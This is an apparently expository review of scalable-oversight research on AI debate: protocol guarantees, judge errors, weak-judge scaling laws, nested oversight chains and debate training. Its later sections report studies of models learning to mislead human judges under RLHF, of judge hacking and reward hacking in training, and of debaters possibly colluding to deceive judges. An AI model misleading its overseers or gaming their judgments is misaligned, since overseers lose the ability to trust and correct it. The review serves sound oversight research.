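*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with simpler rules. Alice again divides her conclusion into claims, but now says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors would be enough to overturn it. If he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks one claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the claims support the conclusion, and the debate continues with that claim.

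Suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 published papers support a method, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the conclusion, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false one, even if he has no idea which they are. If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single false example overturns the majority, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. He would then object that the argument is too sensitive.

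The number of human judgments therefore depends on the argument. If Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of continuing to track an error in each round, his chance of reaching it after *d* rounds is at least 1 in ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching Alice. At five minutes per final judgment, these debates would take about 16 hours to judge. Checking every claim would take 99³ judgments, or almost a million.

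Bob's guaranteed chance falls quickly as the number of rounds grows. With ten rounds and the same ρ, it is about one in a million. People could not make the millions of judgments this would require for one piece of work, although Irving and colleagues had already proposed that models trained to predict human verdicts should judge most debates. The result is much less encouraging than 43 bits for a trillion steps because Bob is no longer assumed to know where the error is.

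Unlike prover–estimator debate, the new method gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can work with substantially fewer consultations of human judgment on the same argument if it treats that judgment as a black box, meaning that debaters can ask what a person would decide but can't examine how the person decides it. They doubt that anyone could examine this, since it would be like reading the source code of human judgment.

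### Reasoning that does not divide into steps

All these methods assume that Alice can divide her work into claims that a person can judge. Irving and colleagues test this idea with a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is on page 1,729, and Bob defends that page. They narrow their dispute to a single inference. Both accept that a forgetful functor is unique, that it has a unique left adjoint, and that this left adjoint is the free functor from sets to groups. Bob concludes that the free functor must be unique, and Alice denies it.

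A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice claimed that this was the first mistake, so if she loses this point, she can't move on to another. A judge with five minutes could apparently decide whether a proof is valid after other people have spent years working on it.

But a word's meaning could change between steps, as that of "robust" did in the example from the safety case sketch. In this branch of mathematics, "unique" usually means unique apart from differences that don't matter for the purpose. A debater could point out a switch to the everyday meaning, but would have to explain the difference to someone who knows none of the mathematics. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and think it is an open question whether people are good at checking statements whose words they don't understand.

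Some reasoning depends on weighing many considerations together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure this works in general. It works if the considerations can simply be added up. But a doctor might diagnose a rare disease because five ordinary symptoms appear together in an unusual pattern. Debating any one symptom would be pointless, since each is common and nobody disputes that the patient has it.

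Every step can be acceptable even when the result is not. Irving and colleagues found this problem in simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater can choose random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely outcome. Research involves similar choices, such as which years to include, how to treat missing answers and which outliers to remove. Suppose an analyst makes 20 such decisions, each between two equally defensible options, and always takes the one that favours her conclusion. A judge who examines any single decision will find nothing wrong with it, but coin tosses would produce the same 20 choices only about once in a million attempts.

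Bob could object to the pattern, making it a separate claim, but the judge would then need to consider all 20 decisions together. Bob could also present an equally defensible analysis that reaches the opposite conclusion. Irving and colleagues considered a similar reply for simulations and warned that a dishonest debater could use it against reasonable results too.

### When the judge gets a step wrong

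In the theory, the judge is always right about the final step. The protocols for limited debaters go further and define the correct answer by how humans would judge the smallest claims. Real judges make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether those mistakes are random or ones a debater can predict.

Suppose Alice presents a correct argument with 100 necessary steps, and judges are right about each step 99% of the time. If judges check every step and their errors are independent, the chance that they approve the whole argument is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Having three judges vote on each step raises this to 97%. In cross-examination, only the step that Bob disputes is checked, so if errors are random, a single judge is right 99% of the time.

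Now suppose that judges make no random errors, but they all misjudge the same 1% of steps. Their average accuracy is still 99%. If Alice's argument contains any of these steps, a dishonest Bob who knows which they are will dispute one. The chance that it contains none is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the correct argument is accepted only 37% of the time, and asking more judges doesn't help.

| Judges' errors on 1% of steps | Judges check all 100 steps | Judge checks only the step Bob disputes |
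|---|---|---|
| Random slips, one judge per step | 37% | 99% |
| Random slips, three judges per step | 97% | More than 99.9% |
| The same kinds of step always misjudged | 37% | 37% |

The percentages are the chance that a correct argument is accepted when Bob is dishonest. A dishonest Alice can use the same weakness by building a false argument whose only flaw is in a step that judges will approve. An honest Bob can then lose even if he identifies the flaw.

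Length makes this problem worse. If judges would misjudge an average of one step in a million, an argument with a million steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one such step. The amount a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the argument's length, but the judge's error rate must fall in proportion to the length. A score of 88% on questions about short stories is very little evidence of whether judges could meet such a standard. Whether debaters will discover which steps people misjudge depends on how developers train the debaters.

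Choosing claims at random could reduce the danger in the method that Li and colleagues propose. The structure of the argument determines the probability of choosing each claim, so a computer could choose instead of Bob. Bob could then no longer steer an honest Alice towards claims that people misjudge, but a dishonest Alice could still rest her case on them.

### One step of a movie review at a time

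*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the research nonprofit Ought, tested whether people can judge an argument piece by piece. For each of 51 movie reviews by the critic Roger Ebert, a staff member who had read the whole review wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. One claim was that "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The staff member backed the claim with a few smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. Another person who had read the review chose quotations to rebut each step.

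Each participant saw one step at a time, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim. Others assumed that the smaller claims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged each step, and the whole argument failed if their combined estimate for any step was too low. Judges in cross-examination, by contrast, had to approve only a disputed step.

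Ought analysed 49 of the arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in total. It compared the full arguments, which had about four steps on average, with single-step versions that supported the main claim directly with quotations. As a baseline, it asked people to judge the claims with no evidence.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
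| The claim alone | 8% | 55% |
| Quotations for the main claim | 36% | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 42% | 69% |

With the full arguments, only one of the 25 false claims passed, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. If each step had the same independent chance of passing, that chance would be about 81%, and fewer than 2% of correct 20-step arguments would pass under the same rules.

These figures are also too favourable, because Ought chose the passing standard for each type of argument after seeing the data. The 55% for claims without evidence shows how much this choice can raise measured accuracy, since those judges were only guessing. With another standard, accuracy for the full arguments was also 55%. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so small changes in how Ought combined their estimates had large effects on the results. Ought did not establish that the full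 arguments worked better than the single-step versions, and some judges of the full arguments saw more text.

Ought used a looser standard to study the mistakes, and under it nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that essential evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The person writing the rebuttal could only quote from the review, so they couldn't show that the evidence was missing.

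Other mistakes came from taking quotations out of context. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on two quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review, including that one character was a college graduate, showed that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the rebuttal had room for only 200 characters.

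Six of the 12 true claims that failed had evidence that was hard to fit into a small argument. For example, one reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a long description of the heroine's bad day, and no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 failures, so better preparation would probably have helped.

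Ought planned to try longer arguments and to allow rebuttals in the writer's own words, which might have exposed the missing evidence. Its participants were also judging material that was very easy compared with what a large human–AI capability gap would involve. A 5,000-character review takes less than four minutes to read, and anyone who read it could have seen that the activists were not in high school.

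## What happens when the gap between judge and model is widened

If accuracy changes gradually and predictably as the capability gap grows, researchers can measure it at a few small gaps and extrapolate to larger ones. Testing this on people would require many groups of judges whose abilities differ by known amounts. Language models are more convenient because they come in a wide range of strengths. An experimenter can widen the gap by giving the same debaters a weaker judge or the same judge stronger debaters. These two changes have had quite different effects, so the size of the gap alone doesn't predict how well a judge will do.

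### Weaker judges for the same debaters

In 2024, when most debates between models were still about reading comprehension, Kenton and colleagues ran debates with four different judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides and was also the strongest judge. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 were weaker and roughly equal to each other, and Gemma 7B, a small open model, was the weakest. In three of the nine tasks, the judge could not see the debaters' article. In five others, the judge and debaters saw the same text, and in the last they also saw the same image. Graduate-level science questions appeared in two versions, one in which only the debaters had an expert's explanation and one in which nobody did.

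The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Only the debaters could read an article | Judge and debaters saw the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better with debate | Worse with debate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better with debate | No significant difference |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate |
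| Gemma 7B | No benefit | Worse with debate |

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate harmed the judge that matched the debaters (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and the judge furthest below them (Gemma 7B), and helped those in between slightly at most. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage for the debaters to make up, and that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any debate. The benefit to the judges in between is less certain, because GPT-3.5's gain only just reached significance (p = 0.037) and one such result could easily turn up by chance among several comparisons.

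The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half of them about logic puzzles. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

In another comparison, the model chose which answer to defend, either alone (open consultancy) or against a second debater (open debate). On the text tasks without a hidden article, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges in open consultancy believed the model about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges in open debate noticed many more of the model's wrong answers but were a little less accurate when it was right.

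Overall accuracy can hide this difference when the model is usually right. Suppose judges in open consultancy accept 90% of the model's answers, right or wrong, while judges in open debate accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 84% of the time, judges' accuracy is 77% in consultancy and 75% in debate. If the model is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 58% in consultancy and 68% in debate.

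Strengthening the debaters had less effect than changing the judge. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, more persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden and made little difference otherwise. Every debater argued more successfully for the right answer than for the wrong one, but when no article was hidden, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill.

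### From general ability to skill at oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to express such effects as a formula. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat it. Each model receives two Elo ratings for each game, one in each role. If the overseer's rating is *E*₁ and the opponent's is *E*₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

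*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, a 400-point lead 91% and a 400-point deficit 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, while a developer facing a new model is more likely to know its general ability. Engels and colleagues took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. They propose that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. It is flat up to some level of ability *g*₁, rises in a straight line until a higher level *g*₂, and is flat again from there. If *g* is general ability, *E*₀ is the rating on the first flat part, and *m* is the slope, the rating is

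- *E*₀ when *g* is at most *g*₁,
- *E*₀ + *m*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
- *E*₀ + *m*(*g*₂ − *g*₁) when *g* is at least *g*₂.

In chess, toddlers are on the first flat part of the curve, where a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game. Perfect players of noughts and crosses are on the last flat part, because more intelligence can't improve their play.

To test the curve, the researchers had models write programs for a counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. The weakest models' programs played about equally badly, stronger models' programs played better, and the improvement stopped once models found the winning strategy. The curve fitted the weaker models less well than the others.

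A curve of this shape makes it hard to project from a narrow range. Measurements taken only on a flat part suggest that ability doesn't matter, and measurements taken only on the slope don't show where the slope ends. The data would look tidy in both cases, as with the two curves that fitted the same pair of results.

Engels and colleagues then tested up to 14 models in four games: debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. In Mafia, a party game, five players try to work out through discussion which of the six is secretly working against the others.

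| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Almost flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall further as the overseen system gets stronger, although the debate estimate levels off at about 50%. A judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time, so the 51.7% estimate for debate is barely better than chance. Random play almost never wins the other games, so 13.5% in Mafia may reflect more skill than the debate figure.

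The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. These estimates for a 400-point gap are therefore extrapolations, along straight lines that leave out the flat part at the top. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four question sets, and on one set neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. Each estimate also assumes that developers divide the gap into the best number of steps, a procedure described below.

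The slopes can still test the claim that accuracy depends only on the difference in ability. Suppose the overseer gains *m* rating points for each point of general ability and the opponent gains *k*. If both become 200 points more able, the difference in their ability stays the same, but the overseer's rating relative to the opponent's changes by 200 × (*m* − *k*) points. With *m* = 0.5 and *k* = 0, an overseer's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 64%. Swapping the slopes would lower it from 50% to 36%. The claim therefore holds only if the slopes are equal, and they differed in all four games.

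People won't become much more able while AI systems improve, so the opponent's slope matters most for human judges. Debate looks promising here because stronger debaters hardly changed the result. Engels and colleagues expected this, since both sides' arguments improve together and largely offset each other. They add that debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which their experiment didn't allow for.

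### Replacing one large gap with several small ones

If a person can't oversee a very capable system directly, she might oversee one slightly more capable than she is and then use it to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It is attractive because human judges would face only a small gap, and models would do the rest of the judging. The short experiments resemble a small gap much more closely than a large one.

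Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for the steps. Let *g* be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and *d* the domain gap, which is the final system's lead over that overseer in the game itself. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has *n* equal steps, its chance of success is

*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*d* − *g* + *g*/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

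If the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0, the final system is far more able than the first overseer in general but only equal to it at this game, so the game must favour overseers. An overseer facing a model of equal general ability would have a 400-point lead and win 91% of the time.

With one step, the first overseer faces the final system and has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, it first faces a model 200 points above it in general ability. It has a 200-point lead in the game, which gives it a 76% chance. That model then faces the final system with the same lead, so the chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. With four steps, each overseer has a 300-point lead and an 85% chance, but the chance that all four steps succeed is only 52%.

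Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds another chance to fail. In this example, the chance of success at a single step can never exceed 91%, however small the step, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail somewhere. If the game doesn't favour the overseer at all, so that the domain gap is also 400, adding even a second step lowers the overall chance of success.

| Steps | Domain gap 0: each step | Domain gap 0: whole chain | Domain gap 400: each step | Domain gap 400: whole chain |
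|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% | 44% | Less than 0.1% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the domain gap equals the general gap, as in the last two columns. When the game overwhelmingly favours overseers, the best number of steps approaches *g* × ln 10 / 400, which is about 2 for a gap of 400 points and 9 for a gap of 1,500. A chain of steps therefore makes oversight safer only when the game already favours overseers.

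The percentages in the example are far from what a developer would want. A 99% chance of success over four steps would require a chance of about 99.75% at each step, which takes a lead of roughly 1,040 points. Developers might also have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of systems. If each repetition carried a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the cumulative chance would reach one half after 69 repetitions.

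The calculation also assumes that success at one step produces a trustworthy overseer for the next, but winning a game shows much less than that. In a debate, success means only that the judge chose the right answer to a question. A model might argue truthfully about mathematics but be lenient towards copies of itself when it acts as judge. A person could then oversee its mathematical debates perfectly and still hand the next step to a bad overseer. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that errors in a real chain could depend on one another, which might make them either accumulate or shrink.

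### When a weaker judge changes which method is best

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that the ranking of methods changed with the strength of the judge. They collected 620 instances in which two strong models disagreed about an expert-level question and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In what they call disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended and could change their answers.

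| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models (double consultancy) | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the models whose arguments they judged. One of the two debaters was always right, so guessing would have scored 50%, and on average the debates did not help these judges do better than that. Reading the same models' independent arguments was more useful.

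For one of their two pairs of advisers, the researchers then sorted judges into three levels by how well they answered alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points at the other two levels. These reversals are small, and the researchers couldn't confirm them with the other pair of advisers because the judges there hardly differed in ability. The reversals still count against the claim that the methods rank the same at every gap.

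Disagreement resolution did well with weak judges largely because the judges had little to do. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the trials Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always accepting the stronger model's answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than any of the methods. The same strategy beat most human judges in open consultancy, and it has the same weakness here. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and concede that a dishonest model could defeat either method. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy at a large gap might therefore choose the one with the least oversight.

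### What a judge can take from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend a view it considers wrong. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which is the same procedure without the critic.

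The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarising what they had been told.

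| Debaters and judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself (without critic, with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
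| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results. Debate helped when the gap was widest (50 percentage points) and when it was narrowest (8.5 points), but not when it was 8.7 or 13.2 points.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. For example, if a critic objects that a program fails on an empty list, the judge has to trace the program with that input, rather than simply report that one side found a fault and the other denied it.

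Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether either failure alone would stop debate from helping. Elasky and colleagues regard the explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings.

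Where debate helped, judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, while their rejection rate for correct ones was about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, a second independent adviser didn't produce the same gain, so extra text or computing time alone doesn't explain the critic's effect.

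A simple model shows why a wider gap can help as well as harm. Suppose the judge alone is right about a fraction *a* of solutions and the critic about a fraction *c*. The judge adopts the critic's verdict in the fraction *v* of cases where he can check it, and otherwise keeps his own. The critic then improves his accuracy by

*v* × (*c* − *a*).

Widening the gap raises *c* − *a* because the critic has more to contribute, but it may lower *v* by making the critic's claims harder to check. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the critic 82%, checking 95% of the claims adds only about 2 points. If those figures are 65% and 85%, checking 80% of the claims adds 16 points. With a far more able critic, they might be 50% and 95%, but a judge who could check only 5% of the claims would again gain about 2 points.

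This pattern resembles what Kenton and colleagues found, with a possible benefit at moderate gaps and none at either extreme. It also suggests how a wide gap could do harm. A judge who can't check a claim may believe it anyway. He would gain the whole difference between *c* and *a* with an honest critic, but a dishonest one could leave him less accurate than he was alone.

To project accuracy to a larger gap, researchers would need to know how *v* changes, but there is little evidence on this. Gemini 3 Flash checked its debaters' claims in 91% of the reviewed verdicts despite solving only a fifth as many puzzles as they did. The judges who stopped checking were much closer to their debaters in problem-solving ability. Checking may therefore depend partly on a judge's habits as well as on the gap, and training or clearer instructions could improve those habits. These results don't show what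 would happen with claims that no available judge could check even with the best habits.

### Models in place of people

Most evidence about widening the gap comes from using weaker models as judges, because they are cheap. But it is unclear whether they behave like people. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgments but had mixed effects on models' judgments.

One reason to expect such differences is that models and people are weak at different things. A small model may know more facts than any person and still lose track of a short logical argument. The logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro failed start from statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask what follows about Fae. Many people could solve them with a pencil but might know nothing about the chemistry in another task. A single measure of ability hides these differences, so a model that matches people's average score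 on a set of questions could still respond quite differently from people to a debate about those questions.

There is also no agreed place for a human judge on the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted. Chatbot Arena rates chatbots, and its ratings partly reflect which answers people like. To predict how a person would do against a system rated 400 points above her, researchers would first have to establish her rating, which might be high for everyday reasoning and very low for medicine.

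Judge and debaters also often come from the same developer, as they did in all five of Elasky's pairings. Models trained on similar data may share misconceptions, so the judge would miss errors that a person would notice. They may also recognise their own style. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as less persuasive than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that models favour arguments from their own family. People have biases too, but there is no reason to think they would be the same.

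The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the results. Elasky's first pairing gained 14 points from debate with the main judge prompt but only 7.3 with a simpler one, mostly because the judge did better without the critic when given the simpler prompt. In Kenton's experiments, asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made them less accurate or had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that the judges' own reasoning distracted them from better reasoning in the debate. Writing down their reasoning might well make human judges more accurate.

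Model judges have no five-minute limit. They can read a whole transcript in seconds and don't get bored or tired. Experiments with models therefore vary the judge's ability without a shortage of time, while the short experiments with people mostly restrict time without varying ability. Human judges of advanced systems would face both a gap in ability and a shortage of time, and the effects may not add up. For example, a person who could follow an unfamiliar argument in an hour may get nothing from it in five minutes.

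The gaps between models may also be too small to resemble a large gap between humans and AI. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own design, in which the judge and debaters differed only in general capability. It adds that model judges may fail to reproduce human judgment, particularly on subjective questions where prior beliefs matter. Researchers can use newer models to widen the gap, but only by making the debaters stronger or keeping an old judge. Neither approach shows whether people could follow arguments from systems well beyond human ability, which Kenton and colleagues name as a key uncertainty.

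Researchers could test how well model judges substitute for people by giving identical debates to people and to several model judges, then repeating the comparison with stronger debaters. A model judge would be a useful substitute if its accuracy rose and fell with people's across those debates, even if the two were never equal. Matching people's accuracy with today's debaters would not be enough if the two diverged as the debaters improved.

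A weak judge is also at greater risk of being exploited once developers train debaters on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that models in training learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, although an extra round of debate could compensate.

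## Whether judges hold up against models trained to convince them

The fourth premise is that the true side keeps its advantage when developers train models to convince a judge, rather than only instructing them to. In training, the judge scores a model's many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds that scored well. If the judge approves a wrong answer, the algorithm reinforces whatever earned the approval. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns to win a judge's approval without being right.

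Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones, and a model solves 60% of its problems. The judge is right 95% of the time. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Over thousands of problems, training reinforces many of these approved wrong answers, and if they have something in common, more and more of the model's wrong answers will share it. If the judge eventually approves 95% of wrong answers, the judge's accuracy falls to 59%, although the judge hasn't changed and the model still solves 60% of the problems.

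A judge's accuracy therefore depends on how often a model's answers happen to trigger his mistakes before training, and on how easily training can find those mistakes afterwards. Making debaters more capable without this training is a different test. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but they optimised what the models said during debates without retraining them.

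### A model trained for human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged a language model's output before and after the model had such training. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then learns to get high scores from it.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models, small even at the time, to answer QuALITY questions and write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers, and could see the story and the model's argument. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. For each task, the judges evaluated outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing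 which were which.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted (before, after) | People's overall error rate (before, after) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

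The models hardly became more accurate. In the first setting, people choosing between two answers ended up wrong more than half the time. Carelessness doesn't explain the judges' mistakes, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests. The training never used the judges' verdicts, but the model still learned to convince them. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

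Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. They found that the reward models for the reading task scored answers without seeing the story. The code also cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model in training lacked the information to find the answer. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

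They then repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model, complete stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. The hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, although accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the original result was fragile. They did not repeat the human study or the other two settings, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about normal practice.

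The human results remain good evidence of how people judged those particular outputs, but they are poor evidence of how often training produces such outputs. A model that can't find the right answer, and isn't rewarded for giving it, can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive. Part of this problem would also arise at a large capability gap, because a judge who can't tell whether work is correct can't reward correctness. But a far more capable model might be able to find the right answer and argue for it honestly, which the models in this experiment mostly couldn't do.

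### Persuasion with an opponent present

Wen's participants had no opposing debater to expose a misleading argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), two AI debaters accused different suspects in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to a known bias in human judgment, without changing the facts of the story. That side accused the real culprit in some of these debates and the wrong suspect in others.

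Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise identify the culprit 70% of the time, a shift of that size would raise their accuracy to about 79% when the rewriting helped the true side and lower it to about 61% when the rewriting helped the false side.

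If both debaters learn to exploit the same bias, the effects may cancel out, which is one reason to train both sides rather than a single adviser. But the effects won't cancel if the bias helps more with defending falsehoods than truths. The experiment was too small to examine this. It used only four stories, and none of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect on its own.

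Liu and colleagues also kept rewriting each debate until the change had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the intended side and none away from it, so their estimate is probably too high for ordinary debates. It may be too low for trained debaters, because training is a far longer search for persuasive arguments, and even this short search found some that swayed both people and the AI judges.

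### Debate as part of training

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate, though the judges were also models. The researchers expect verdicts to keep improving as debaters become more skilled, as long as the debaters' ability to refute arguments keeps pace with their ability to make them. They assigned each debater a side, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on a judge's verdicts would make a model's own answers more accurate.

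Kenton and colleagues tested this in a debate training experiment published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in an American school competition. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without knowing the answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

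In the baseline, the judge considered each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and tried to convince the judge that it was wrong. The critic's reward was the remaining share of the votes. Training changed the model in both roles but not the judge. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model for correct answers directly.

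Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, while the solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
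|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised the peak by only about two points, or 45% of the difference between the baseline and training on true answers. The comparison also rests on only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. But the stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who lacks true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

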